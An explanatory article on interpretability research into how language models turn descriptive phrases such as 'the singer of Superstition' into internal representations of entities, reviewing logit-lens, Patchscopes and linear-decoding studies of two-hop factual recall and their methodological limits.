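# How language models turn descriptions into the entities they describe

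## Names, descriptions and entities inside a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. For the text "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a correct continuation is "Lula", the first name of Stevie Wonder's mother. The text refers to Wonder only as "the singer of 'Superstition'". Researchers who study such phrases want to know whether the description produces the same internal representation as the name "Stevie Wonder" would. The answer depends a good deal on what "the same" means.

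The example comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), which treats a relation as a function. The function *singer* takes the song and returns Stevie Wonder. The prompt nests two such functions: mother(singer(Superstition)). "Superstition" is the starting entity, the only one the text names, and *singer of* is the linking relation. Stevie Wonder is the described entity, and "the singer of 'Superstition'" is a descriptive mention of him. Papers on two-step questions usually call him the bridge entity because he connects the song to his mother, Lula. The first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from him to Lula.

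A model can write "The singer is Stevie Wonder" before it answers, visibly turning the description into a name. If it answers straight away, any hops it makes are latent, meaning they happen inside the network and don't appear in the output. But a correct answer doesn't show that they happened. If the training text often mentions "Superstition" and Lula close together, a model could learn to go directly from one to the other. This kind of route is a shortcut, because it reaches the right answer without passing through the described entity. Yang and colleagues expected models to mix several routes, from shallow word co-occurrence to real composition, so they examined the inside of the network as well as its answers.

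### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. The list has about 32,000 entries for Llama-2-7B, a Meta model that many of these studies use, and about 128,000 for Llama-3-8B. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words break in odd places. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Names are often split too. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) found that 87% of the names in a standard labelled collection took two or more tokens, with a median of three.

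The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-2-7B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in the same model). Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every token position. A twelve-token prompt therefore produces 384 hidden states in Llama-2-7B, and any claim about "the model's representation of Stevie Wonder" is a claim about the hidden states at particular tokens and layers.

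Each layer has two main components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer"). Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, then uses them to mix information from those positions. The hidden state at "singer" therefore can't contain information about "Superstition", which comes later. The MLP transforms the hidden state at each position separately. According to one influential hypothesis, MLP layers act as a memory for facts, with a pattern in the incoming hidden state as the key and the layer's output as the stored value. Morand and colleagues note that later work has challenged this. Both components add their output to the existing hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can persist into late ones.

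The individual numbers in a hidden state are seldom interpretable, so researchers look for features, which are directions or learned units in the hidden states that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. A direction is active to the extent that the hidden state points along it. The idea that concepts correspond to directions, or to small groups of them, is still a hypothesis, but research on entities gives it some support. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) searched for the directions that best separate labelled groups and used them to reduce Llama-2-7B's hidden states from 4,096 dimensions to 20. They could still sort mentions by entity almost as well as with the full vectors.

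### How a name comes together at its last token

The token "Space" could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". Because attention reaches only backwards, the hidden state at "Space" can't reflect which of these follows. The whole name first becomes available at its last token. Attention brings in information from the earlier tokens there, and over the first several layers the hidden state comes to reflect the entity instead of the piece of text. Some names can be identified before their last token. Feucht and colleagues note that after "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

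Feucht and colleagues' evidence for this process is indirect. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a nearby token from a hidden state, and applied them to thousands of names. Within the early layers, the probes lost the ability to recover the current and preceding tokens at the last token of a name, but not at other positions. They suggest that the tokens "Star" and "Wars" may be replaced by a representation of *Star Wars*. They tested only Llama models.

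*Patchscopes* (2024) offers a more direct view. Its method copies a hidden state into a second prompt, in place of a word, and has the model put into words what the state encodes. In one example, Vicuna 13B read "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the hidden state was taken from the last token. With the state from the first two layers, the model wrote about a country in the United Kingdom. With the state from the fourth and fifth layers, it described the title of princess but no particular holder. It first described Diana herself with the state from the sixth layer. "Princess of Wales" has described several women, and the hidden state seems to encode this general sense before it encodes one of them. This is a single example, but the paper reports the same gradual pattern for most entities.

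It would be wrong to conclude that the last token holds everything about the name. Morand and colleagues trained a vector that prompts a model to write out a name from its last hidden state. With nothing else to go on, Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, reproduced 64% of names exactly. With the original sentence available to copy from, it reproduced 93%. The model evidently doesn't need to store the full spelling at the last token, since attention can fetch it from the text. (A failure to spell a name is also not a failure to represent the entity: their scoring counted "New York City" as an error where the text had "NYC".)

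The name "Stevie Wonder" produces different hidden states in different sentences, so it has no single fixed vector. One name can also belong to several entities. Sakata and colleagues measured how closely mentions of one entity cluster together and how well they separate from mentions of others. In Llama-2-7B, mentions of the country Georgia and the American state of Georgia start out mixed but are clearly separate by layer 8. Different wordings for one entity, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" for the same team, also tend to cluster, but less well when the wordings have very little in common. These measurements slightly overstate how well the models do this, because each sentence was entered twice and only the second pass was measured. They still suggest a fair standard for descriptions. The vector for "the singer of 'Superstition'" need only be about as close to a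 vector for "Stevie Wonder" as the vectors for two occurrences of the name are to each other.

### Which descriptions can be resolved

A description has a described entity only if exactly one thing fits it. In *On Denoting* (1905), the philosopher Bertrand Russell held that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness. "The father of Charles II" meets this condition, but "the son of So-and-so" does not if the man has several sons, although people say it anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks Russell's analysis into separate claims, including that something fits the description and that at most one thing does. "The first person in space" meets both conditions, while "the senator from Ohio" fails the second because it fits two people, and "the first person on Mars" fails the first because it fits nobody.

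Everyday usage and the test sets are both looser than this. Yang and colleagues kept facts in which the second entity is the only one that fits or the best-known one. Even their own example fits only as the best-known one. Other musicians have recorded "Superstition", but the phrase refers to Stevie Wonder because he wrote the song and made it famous.

A description can also fit different people at different times. "The president of France" fitted Jacques Chirac in 2000 and Emmanuel Macron in 2020, and a model's training text, which spans many years, pairs the phrase with both. Unless the prompt gives a date, the description has no single name whose representation it should match. A test prompt in *Patchscopes* begins "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The company will always be Microsoft, but its chief executive changes. Relations such as authorship or parentage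 are safer for comparing descriptions with names, because a mismatch over an office-holder may only mean that the training text is old.

### What "the same representation" can mean

Scholars disagree about when an internal state counts as a representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term. Some require only that the state carry information about something. Others require the information to be in a format that the rest of the system could use, or want evidence that the system does use it. The retina's output, for instance, contains information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs a lot of further processing. Claims that a description and a name have "the same representation" differ in a similar way, and four versions recur in this research.

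The weakest claim is that a researcher can decode the name from the description's hidden state. The logit lens does this by applying the model's output layer directly to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. If "Stevie" then ranks high at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", the name is decodable there. There is evidence against the claim if the decoder recovers Stevie Wonder at least as readily after "the singer of 'Thriller'", or equally well from a network with random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, used controls of this kind on descriptions of everyday objects, and ranked each correct name against ten others of similar familiarity and token count. Trained probes need a further check, since they can succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check,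 which also trains the probe on random labels and measures how much better it does on the real ones. A failed decoding is only weak evidence that the name is absent. In Cárdenas Piepereit's experiments, one measure detected name information in hidden states where a Patchscopes-style reading stayed near chance.

A somewhat stronger claim is that the name and the description activate the same features. To test it, a researcher compares the features active at the end of "Stevie Wonder" with those active at the end of the description. Some overlap is almost certain and means little, because both phrases concern a singer and popular music. The description also mentions a song, so complete overlap would be surprising. The claim fails if the features particular to Stevie Wonder stay inactive for the description, or if "the singer of 'Thriller'" shares just as many features with his name. A researcher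 can also easily mislabel a feature. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Judged by correlation alone, such a cell could equally well represent the boundary between two objects or a bit of texture. A supposed Stevie Wonder feature might likewise be a feature for Motown records.

A hidden state can pass both of these tests and still play no part in the answer. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, describes this as a known limitation of probes and recommends altering the hidden states to see whether the output changes accordingly. The third claim is therefore that exchanging the representation changes later answers to match. In a swap, a researcher removes Stevie Wonder's representation from the hidden states of the description and replaces it with, say, Michael Jackson's, taken from a text that names him. The answer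 about the mother should change from Lula to Katherine, and an answer about the birthplace from Saginaw to Gary. It would count against the claim if the answers stayed the same or became nonsense, or if a random vector of the same length had the same effect. The number of hidden states copied also matters. Cárdenas Piepereit warns that copying those of every token in a description comes close to copying the description itself.

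Mistakes also help test whether a model relies on the entity it has picked for a description. If it takes the wrong person for the singer of a song, its later answers should be true of that person. The philosopher Harding counts the possibility of misrepresentation as one of three criteria for a representation, alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this requirement, arguing that misrepresentation by itself explains nothing, while *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) keeps it. The requirement seems worth keeping for descriptions, because an error that carries through to later answers is hard to explain unless the model relied on the entity it had picked.

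The most demanding claim is that the description gives the same access to the entity's facts as the name. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) illustrates this with an old philosophical example. A person who knows that "the morning star" and "the evening star" are interchangeable should answer questions about Venus equally well under either. Suppose a model completes "The singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Stevie Wonder" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula", but fails on "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It has both facts but cannot reach the second through the description. This is evidence against equal access, and stronger evidence if it happens across many facts about him. A fact that the model also gets wrong under the name is not evidence either way. Success is harder to interpret, because shortcuts could produce equally good answers without any representation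 of Stevie Wonder, so equal access does not guarantee that a swap would work.

A name and a description of the same entity are not always interchangeable. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) compares "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" with "She wants to meet the first person in space". One can be true and the other false if she doesn't know that Gagarin went to space. By contrast, "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. Wu and colleagues found no sign that GPT-2 and BERT, both now very old models, represented this difference. To handle it properly, a model would need to keep some record of which phrase the text used, even after linking both phrases to the same man.

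## How a description can be turned into an entity, step by step

To get from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to Stevie Wonder, a model has to recall one fact about a song. Most explanations of how it might do so start from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which traced how models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is "Apple"). The study used GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), which are tiny by current standards. Its percentages are out of date, but later work on descriptions still builds on its account.

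### Recalling a single fact

In this account, the early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, a process called enrichment. Meanwhile, attention carries the relation ("is owned by") to the prompt's last token, where the model predicts the answer. In the upper layers, attention copies the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's enriched hidden state to the prompt's last token.

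To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and counted how many of the 50 highest-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of matching tokens rose through the layers to nearly half. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

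They then blocked the prompt's last token from attending to other positions, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this drop came from earlier layers, so they think the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does.

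The evidence for the final step, extracting the answer, is less consistent. In GPT-2, the output of at least one attention layer, read on its own through the logit lens, had the answer as its top word in 68% of prompts, compared with 31% for MLP layers. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject state, so attention does much more than copy the top-ranked word. But *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which covers six Llama and Pythia models, found that MLP layers put the final answer on top more often than attention did when the models answered two-hop prompts correctly. Which component extracts the answer may well depend on the model and the prompt.

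### Recall inside a description

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" ends where "Apple" should come next. A descriptive mention usually isn't followed by the name of the entity it describes. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the word after the description is "is", and the answer is "Lula", so "Stevie" never appears. If the same mechanism works here, it has to produce a representation of Stevie Wonder in the middle of the prompt, where it doesn't help predict the next word, and keep it available for later positions to use.

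The steps carry over fairly directly. The early MLP layers enrich the last token of the title with facts about the song, such as its singer, year and record label. Attention can also copy information to that token from "singer of", just before the title. One hidden state then contains both the song's facts and the relation, so either an MLP layer or attention could select the singer without moving more information between positions. Attention at later tokens, especially the final "is", can then retrieve Wonder from the title. Biran and colleagues propose this route for "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where they could often decode John Lennon at the end of "Imagine".

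In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show that an MLP can make such a selection. They trained a one-layer model on random facts. Each subject's vector came to contain the sum of that subject's attributes, and a small MLP picked out the one that matched the relation. They then replaced every fact with a new one, rewrote the subject vectors to match and left the MLP unchanged. It still picked the right attribute in a substantial share of cases, so it must have learned a general way of selecting attributes rather than a list of answers.

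When the toy model's vectors were too small to hold everything, 78% to 84% of its mistakes were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. The equivalent mistake with a description would be giving the song's record label instead of its singer. Ravfogel and colleagues leave the question of whether large models fail in this way to future work.

### What word order allows

Because attention reaches only backwards, word order limits where a model can form a representation of the described entity. The hidden state at "singer" is the same in "the singer of 'Superstition'" and "the singer of 'Thriller'", so it can't distinguish Stevie Wonder from Michael Jackson. The model can't form a representation of Wonder until it reaches the song title, and usually does so only at the title's last token.

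The relation can also come after the title. "'Superstition's singer" and "'Superstition's record label" are identical up to the end of the title, so the hidden state there is the same for both. It may well contain Wonder, since enrichment doesn't depend on the relation, but only as one of many facts about the song. Unless earlier text reveals the relation, the model can't mark him as the phrase's referent until it reaches "singer". A researcher who decodes "Stevie" from the title in this phrase has therefore found only a fact about the song.

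Measurements agree with the derivation for both word orders. In "of" phrases, where the relation comes first, Biran and colleagues decoded the described entity at the end of the starting entity. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used prompts with the starting entity first and found that the described entity was already highly probable at the relation's position. Geva and colleagues compared the two orders and found that subject information reached the last token in the same layers either way. But their prompts always put both the subject and the relation before the answer slot, so they don't test where the model resolves a description.

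Word order also matters for the second hop. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", both relations come before the title, so by the title's last token the model has everything it needs to make both hops, or to take a shortcut from the song directly to Lula. In "'Superstition''s singer's mother", the model can form Wonder on "singer" and then Lula on "mother".

This tidier order doesn't give the model any more layers. Attention reads the previous layer's output at earlier positions, so information can't move from a later layer to an earlier one. If a representation of Wonder forms on "singer" in layer 15 of 32, the token "mother" can read it only from layer 16 onwards. The same limit applies when both hops happen on the title. If the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his mother, the model can identify Wonder and still fail to answer.

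### A linear approximation of recall

Geva and colleagues describe where recall happens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked what the computation is, and found that for many relations a simple formula imitates it:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

Here $s$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and $o$ is the final-layer hidden state from which the output layer picks the first token of the answer. The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fixed for each relation, so the same $W$ and $b$ should map "Superstition" to "Stevie" and "Thriller" to "Michael".

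A small example with invented numbers shows what each part does. Suppose hidden states have three numbers instead of thousands, and the three numbers in the result are simply the scores for the words "Stevie", "Michael" and "music". For the relation *singer of*, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_{\text{Superstition}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

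Then $Ws = (2, 0, 3)$, so "music" has the highest score, because any song is strongly associated with music. Adding $b$ gives $(3, 1, 0)$, and "Stevie" now has the highest score. For "Thriller", with $s = (0, 1, 3)$, the result is $(1, 3, 0)$, and "Michael" has the highest score. The term $Ws$ depends on the song, while $b$ is the same for every song and raises the scores of words that could be a singer's name relative to other words.

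Hernandez and colleagues obtained $W$ without training, by computing how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly (the Jacobian of the model's own computation) and averaging this over eight examples. The change in $o$ predicted by this $W$ has roughly the right direction but is too small, so they multiplied $W$ by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. This raised average agreement with the model's own answers from 43% to 59%.

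The researchers tested 47 relations. For 48% of them, the formula gave the model's own answer for most subjects. It did worst where the answers are names of people or companies. No linear method they tried got above 6% on a company's chief executive, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. This is awkward for a theory of descriptions, because many descriptions refer to people. They also didn't test the step from a song to its singer, and the closest relation they tested goes from a lead singer to the band.

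Newer models show the same spread. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital and 7.5% of the time for a person's father. Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers chose the settings on the same subjects they scored and a match needs only the first token. In the data, 58% of the distinct fathers share a first token with another father. For people's universities, the model's answer was "University" in 54 of 91 cases, so we can't tell whether it had the right one.

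Rohweder and colleagues think the spread depends more on the subjects than on the relations. They put each name into the prompt "{} is known for", with no relation, and used the Jacobian to estimate which words the name's hidden state makes more likely. The linear formula tended to fit better for relations whose answers ranked higher in this test, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. For example, a country's name brings up its capital, but a person's name seldom brings up their father. If they are right, "the singer of" a hit song should be among the easier descriptions. The finding is a correlation, and it doesn't hold for relations with very few or very many possible answers.

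Each relation's $W$ is also only weakly specific to that relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country something belongs to, which several relations share. Rohweder and colleagues got a compatible result by combining $b$ from *capital of* with $Ws$ from *largest city of* for 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The mixture named 12 capitals, as many as the unmixed formula did, and $b$ alone named none. In these cases $b$ seems to specify the relation, while $Ws$ supplies what the model associates with the country.

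The answer may be present even when the fit is poor. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each relation, using far more than eight examples, to predict the output layer's vector for the answer's first token from a name's hidden state. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The causal evidence in this work comes only from the toy models.

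### The word about to be said and the name already read

The linear formula produces a state from which the model can write "Stevie", and Ravfogel and colleagues' probes target the same kind of state. To recall who Wonder's mother is, the model needs a different state, the one it forms when it reads "Stevie Wonder" in a text. Enrichment fills that state with facts about him.

These two forms of an entity can differ a lot. The model predicts one token at a time, so a state that makes "Stevie" certain needn't settle whether "Wonder" or "Nicks" follows, whereas the reading form sits at the end of the full name. The vectors may also differ, because a model can use one matrix to turn words into vectors when it reads and another to score words when it writes. Finally, by the time a representation of Wonder forms at the song title, some of the early layers that would have added facts on reading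 his name have already run at that position.

Hernandez and colleagues saw a sign of this conflict in GPT-J. For the sport a person plays, their formula worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They suggest that the late layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one. When they removed the words between the athlete and the sport, the sport was itself the next word to predict after the name, and the formula kept improving in the late layers.

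*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) explains that a model can learn to give an entity as an answer and to answer questions about that entity, even if nothing in its training requires it to treat the entity as the same thing in both roles. The experimenters tested whether the model could get to the second fact from the hidden state that should contain the described entity, as it could from the entity's name. It failed completely on combinations unlike those in training. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a matching result for a simplified model. Without training examples that connect the two forms of the entity, their vectors stay nearly orthogonal (they have almost nothing in common), and the model learns both facts but can't chain them.

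Both results come from models trained on artificial facts. In ordinary training text, famous names often appear in both roles, and *Identity Bridge* calls the equivalence trivial for well-trained large models. The mismatch is therefore a proven obstacle in small models but only a plausible one in large models.

### What would make the two forms coincide

Using the same matrix for reading and writing words is a partial remedy, because it equates the vectors only at the bottom and top of the network, and the described entity forms somewhere in between. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tested a stronger version. Its basic model shares the matrix and also runs all its layers twice, so that the second pass can look up facts about whatever the first pass found. This should solve the timing problem too. The model learned to make two hops, but its accuracy stayed far from perfect, especially on combinations unlike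 those in training.

Training can also make the forms more similar, for instance with examples that give an entity's name and then repeat it. Ordinary text probably has some of this effect already. An article about Stevie Wonder repeats his name many times, and to predict a repetition from an earlier mention, a model has to convert the form it read into the form it writes. A model would get much less of this training on an obscure name that appears once or twice.

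There is some evidence that the forms are already close enough in pretrained models. Biran and colleagues took two-hop prompts that a model had answered wrongly, although it answered each hop correctly on its own. They copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the computation continue. In up to 66% of cases, at least one of the many possible pairs of layers produced the right answer. This figure is a ceiling, because a prompt counted as fixed if any pair worked. The early layers could evidently use a state from a much later layer, which suggests that the model had run out of suitable layers and that the format was not the main obstacle.

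Writing the name out avoids the problem. Once the model has written "Stevie Wonder", it can process the name like any other name in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much smaller a model can be if it does this, using random facts about $N$ entities with $R$ relations each and questions of $k$ hops. A model that must answer without writing anything can use MLP layers whose width grows with $N \cdot R$, which act as a lookup table of all the facts at every hop. Or it can use longer vectors, whose length grows with $R^k \log N$, so that each entity's vector contains the answers to every chain of relations. With ten relations, that means 100 two-hop answers per entity instead of ten single facts. If the model writes down each intermediate entity, a single layer is enough, and the vector length grows only with $R \log N + k$. Random facts are the worst case because one fact doesn't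 help to predict another, so a model trained on real facts may not need to be as large.

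## Decoding the described entity from hidden states

If a model works out who the singer is while it reads "the singer of 'Superstition'", researchers should be able to decode his name from the hidden states at the end of the phrase. This is the weakest of the four claims about a shared representation, and the easiest to test. Yang and colleagues tested it in 2024 on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built a dataset called TwoHopFact, which contains 45,595 two-hop prompts drawn from Wikidata. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author".

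### A score for recall

Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last token of each description, layer by layer, and recorded the log probability of the first token of the described entity's name. They called this the entity recall score:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell} = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\operatorname{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\big)_{\text{Stevie}}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$. LayerNorm rescales it as the model does before its output layer. The matrix $W_U$ then gives a number to every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The subscript selects the first token of the name. A probability of 0.001 gives a score of about −6.9, and higher scores mean stronger recall.

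A single score means little, because "Stevie" might be a fairly likely word anywhere in a text about music. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with two altered versions, one with a different starting entity ("the singer of 'Thriller'") and one with the same song but a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). They drew one substitute of each kind at random for every prompt and counted how often the original description gave the described entity (here, Stevie Wonder) the higher score. Chance would give 50%. The percentages below are for the layer where each model did best.

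| | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall higher than with another starting entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Recall higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Prompt types above 80%, starting entity changed | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Prompt types above 80%, relation changed | 21 of 52 | 27 of 52 | 38 of 52 |

With this many prompts, a lead of even a few points over 50% can't be due to chance, and the effect grows with model size. But the 71% for the 7B model comes from the last layer, where the logit lens just gives the model's own prediction of the next word. The figure means that "Stevie" is usually more likely to come next after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". The 63% comes from layer 20 of 32, so it describes the middle of the network.

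To check that the score measures recall, Yang and colleagues nudged the 7B model's hidden states in the direction that raises it. They then tested whether the name became more likely after a comma, where it could naturally follow ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most middle and late layers, it did so more often than chance. This is mild support, since pushing a state towards the word "Stevie" would almost certainly make "Stevie" more likely soon afterwards.

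They used the same nudge to test whether stronger recall affects the answer. At the best layer, it brought the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts for the three model sizes, where chance would again give 50%. The larger models recalled the described entity more often but showed no sign of using it more.

### Why 71% is not the share of resolved descriptions

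The comparison measures only which score is higher, so a rise in probability from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from one in a thousand to one in two. If the model had no information about who sang the song, the original description would still get the higher score about half the time.

A rough correction is easy to make. Suppose the model resolves a share $p$ of the descriptions, that the score always rises for those, and that it rises or falls by luck for the rest. Then

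$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.71, \qquad \text{so } p = 0.42$$

The same sum gives 56% for the 70B model. With the relation changed, it gives 26% for the 7B model and 52% for the 70B.

Even these figures don't measure how many descriptions the models resolve. The score can rise merely because the song is associated with the singer, which would make the figures too high. It can also miss a singer the model has identified, because the logit lens looks for a single word in the form the model uses for output, and the model doesn't need to output the name at that point. Yang and colleagues also didn't restrict the prompts to facts the models had learned, and a model can't resolve a description if it never learned the fact. TwoHopFact includes prompts about the spouse of Hiromi Suzuki and the singer of "Rêver" (Mylène Farmer) as well as about famous songs.

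Results also vary widely between types of description. For countries described by their national anthem, in prompts that ask for the president, recall was higher than in the version with another anthem in 97%, 92% and 100% of cases for the three model sizes. It was higher than in the version with another relation in 87% to 89% of cases. This type has only 38 prompts, but these rates are too high to be due to chance. Eleven types exceeded 80% in every model under both comparisons. It seems more accurate to say that LLaMA-2 resolves some types of description nearly always and others rarely than to give one overall rate.

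### Reading the state in words

The logit lens finds only words that the model might write next. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes instead, on six models. They started with 82,020 two-hop prompts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and removed those a model could answer without the whole description. For example, they removed this prompt if the model produced "Yoko Ono" for "The spouse of the performer is" or for "The spouse of Imagine is". This left between 70,000 and 74,000 prompts per model.

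From these they sampled two groups for each model. The first contained prompts that the model answered correctly and for which it could also name the performer when asked directly. The second contained prompts that the model got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly when asked separately. Each group has between 172 and 656 prompts, far fewer than the original collection.

The researchers then took the hidden state at the last token of "Imagine" and used it to replace the hidden state of the "x" at the end of a second prompt. Before the "x", this prompt lists three names (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung), each followed by a short description. The researchers counted John Lennon as decoded if the model went on to write about him.

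| Model (number of layers) | Decoded, right answers | Decoded, wrong answers | Mean first layer, right | Mean first layer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

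These percentages look more like shares of resolved descriptions than Yang and colleagues' do, since the model has to name the right person. But the search gave it many chances to do so. For every layer they read from, Biran and colleagues inserted the state into every layer of the second prompt and let the model write three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, that is about 3,000 attempts per prompt, and one success was enough. The percentages also lack a fair baseline, which would be how often the same search produces some other musician's name. The Pythia models are the weakest but have the highest rates, which is a little odd. Perhaps the few facts they know are the most famous ones.

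The two methods seem to differ on when the described entity becomes decodable. With the logit lens, the evidence in LLaMA-2 7B became clearer with depth, whereas with Patchscopes the entity usually appeared within the first third of the layers or shortly after. Biran and colleagues saw both patterns in their own data. States from early layers yielded the name when inserted into the second prompt at a layer followed by further processing. States from late layers yielded it almost only when inserted after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens.

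They conclude that the described entity is already present in early layers in a form that the logit lens misses. This may be right, but their method can detect the entity too early. After the insertion, the state passes through the model's remaining layers, which can also recall facts. Those layers might derive John Lennon from a state that contains only "performer of" and "Imagine". The "first layer" in the table would then be the first layer at which the state contains enough information to identify Lennon, which could be some layers before the model identifies him. The logit lens does no further processing, so it tends to detect the entity too late.

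*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested Patchscopes and a trained alternative on Llama 3 and Ministral. Neither did better than a model that answered without access to the hidden state. A correct reading can therefore come from information already in the reading model.

### Whether the song title is enough

The main objection to both studies is that the decoded entity may come from the name in the description alone. Geva and colleagues found that early layers add facts about a named entity to the hidden state at the last token of its name. The title "Superstition" therefore probably brings up Stevie Wonder in any sentence, including "I heard 'Superstition' on the radio". If so, decoding him from the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" shows only that the model associates the song with him, not that it used the words "the singer of".

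Changing the starting entity doesn't answer this objection, because swapping "Superstition" for "Thriller" removes the association along with the description. Biran and colleagues' filter doesn't answer it either. It removes prompts where the song leads directly to the final answer, Yoko Ono, but they didn't compare readings from "the performer of Imagine" with readings from "Imagine" alone.

Changing the relation does help, since the song stays the same. How much it helps depends on the substitute. For songs, Yang and colleagues used "a critic of", "a rival of", "a plagiarist of" and an unauthorised cover singer. Most of these phrases no longer ask for a singer, so the word "singer" could produce the difference by making all singers' names slightly more likely. An example with invented recall scores for Stevie Wonder shows the problem. Say the score starts at −12, the title "Superstition"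 adds 4, and the word "singer" adds 2:

| | "Superstition" | "Thriller" |
|---|---|---|
| the singer of | −6 | −10 |
| a plagiarist of | −8 | −12 |

The original description, at the top left, scores higher than the version with another song and the version with another relation, so it passes both of Yang and colleagues' comparisons. It does so even though the model has only added up two separate associations. The two comparisons leave out the bottom right, where both the song and the relation are changed. With all four scores, we can see that the right song adds 4 points in either row. If the model used the relation to select a fact about the song, the right song should add more after "the singer of" than after "a plagiarist of".

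Adding associations is enough to resolve "the singer of 'Superstition'", because a model that looks for a famous singer associated with the song will find only Stevie Wonder. The linear formula that Hernandez and colleagues fitted works partly like this, with a term $b$ that raises the scores of the same words whatever the song. The method fails when the starting entity is associated with several people of the same kind. *Jaws* is strongly associated with both Steven Spielberg and John Williams, but "the director of *Jaws*" should bring up Spielberg first, and "the composer of *Jaws*" should bring up Williams first.

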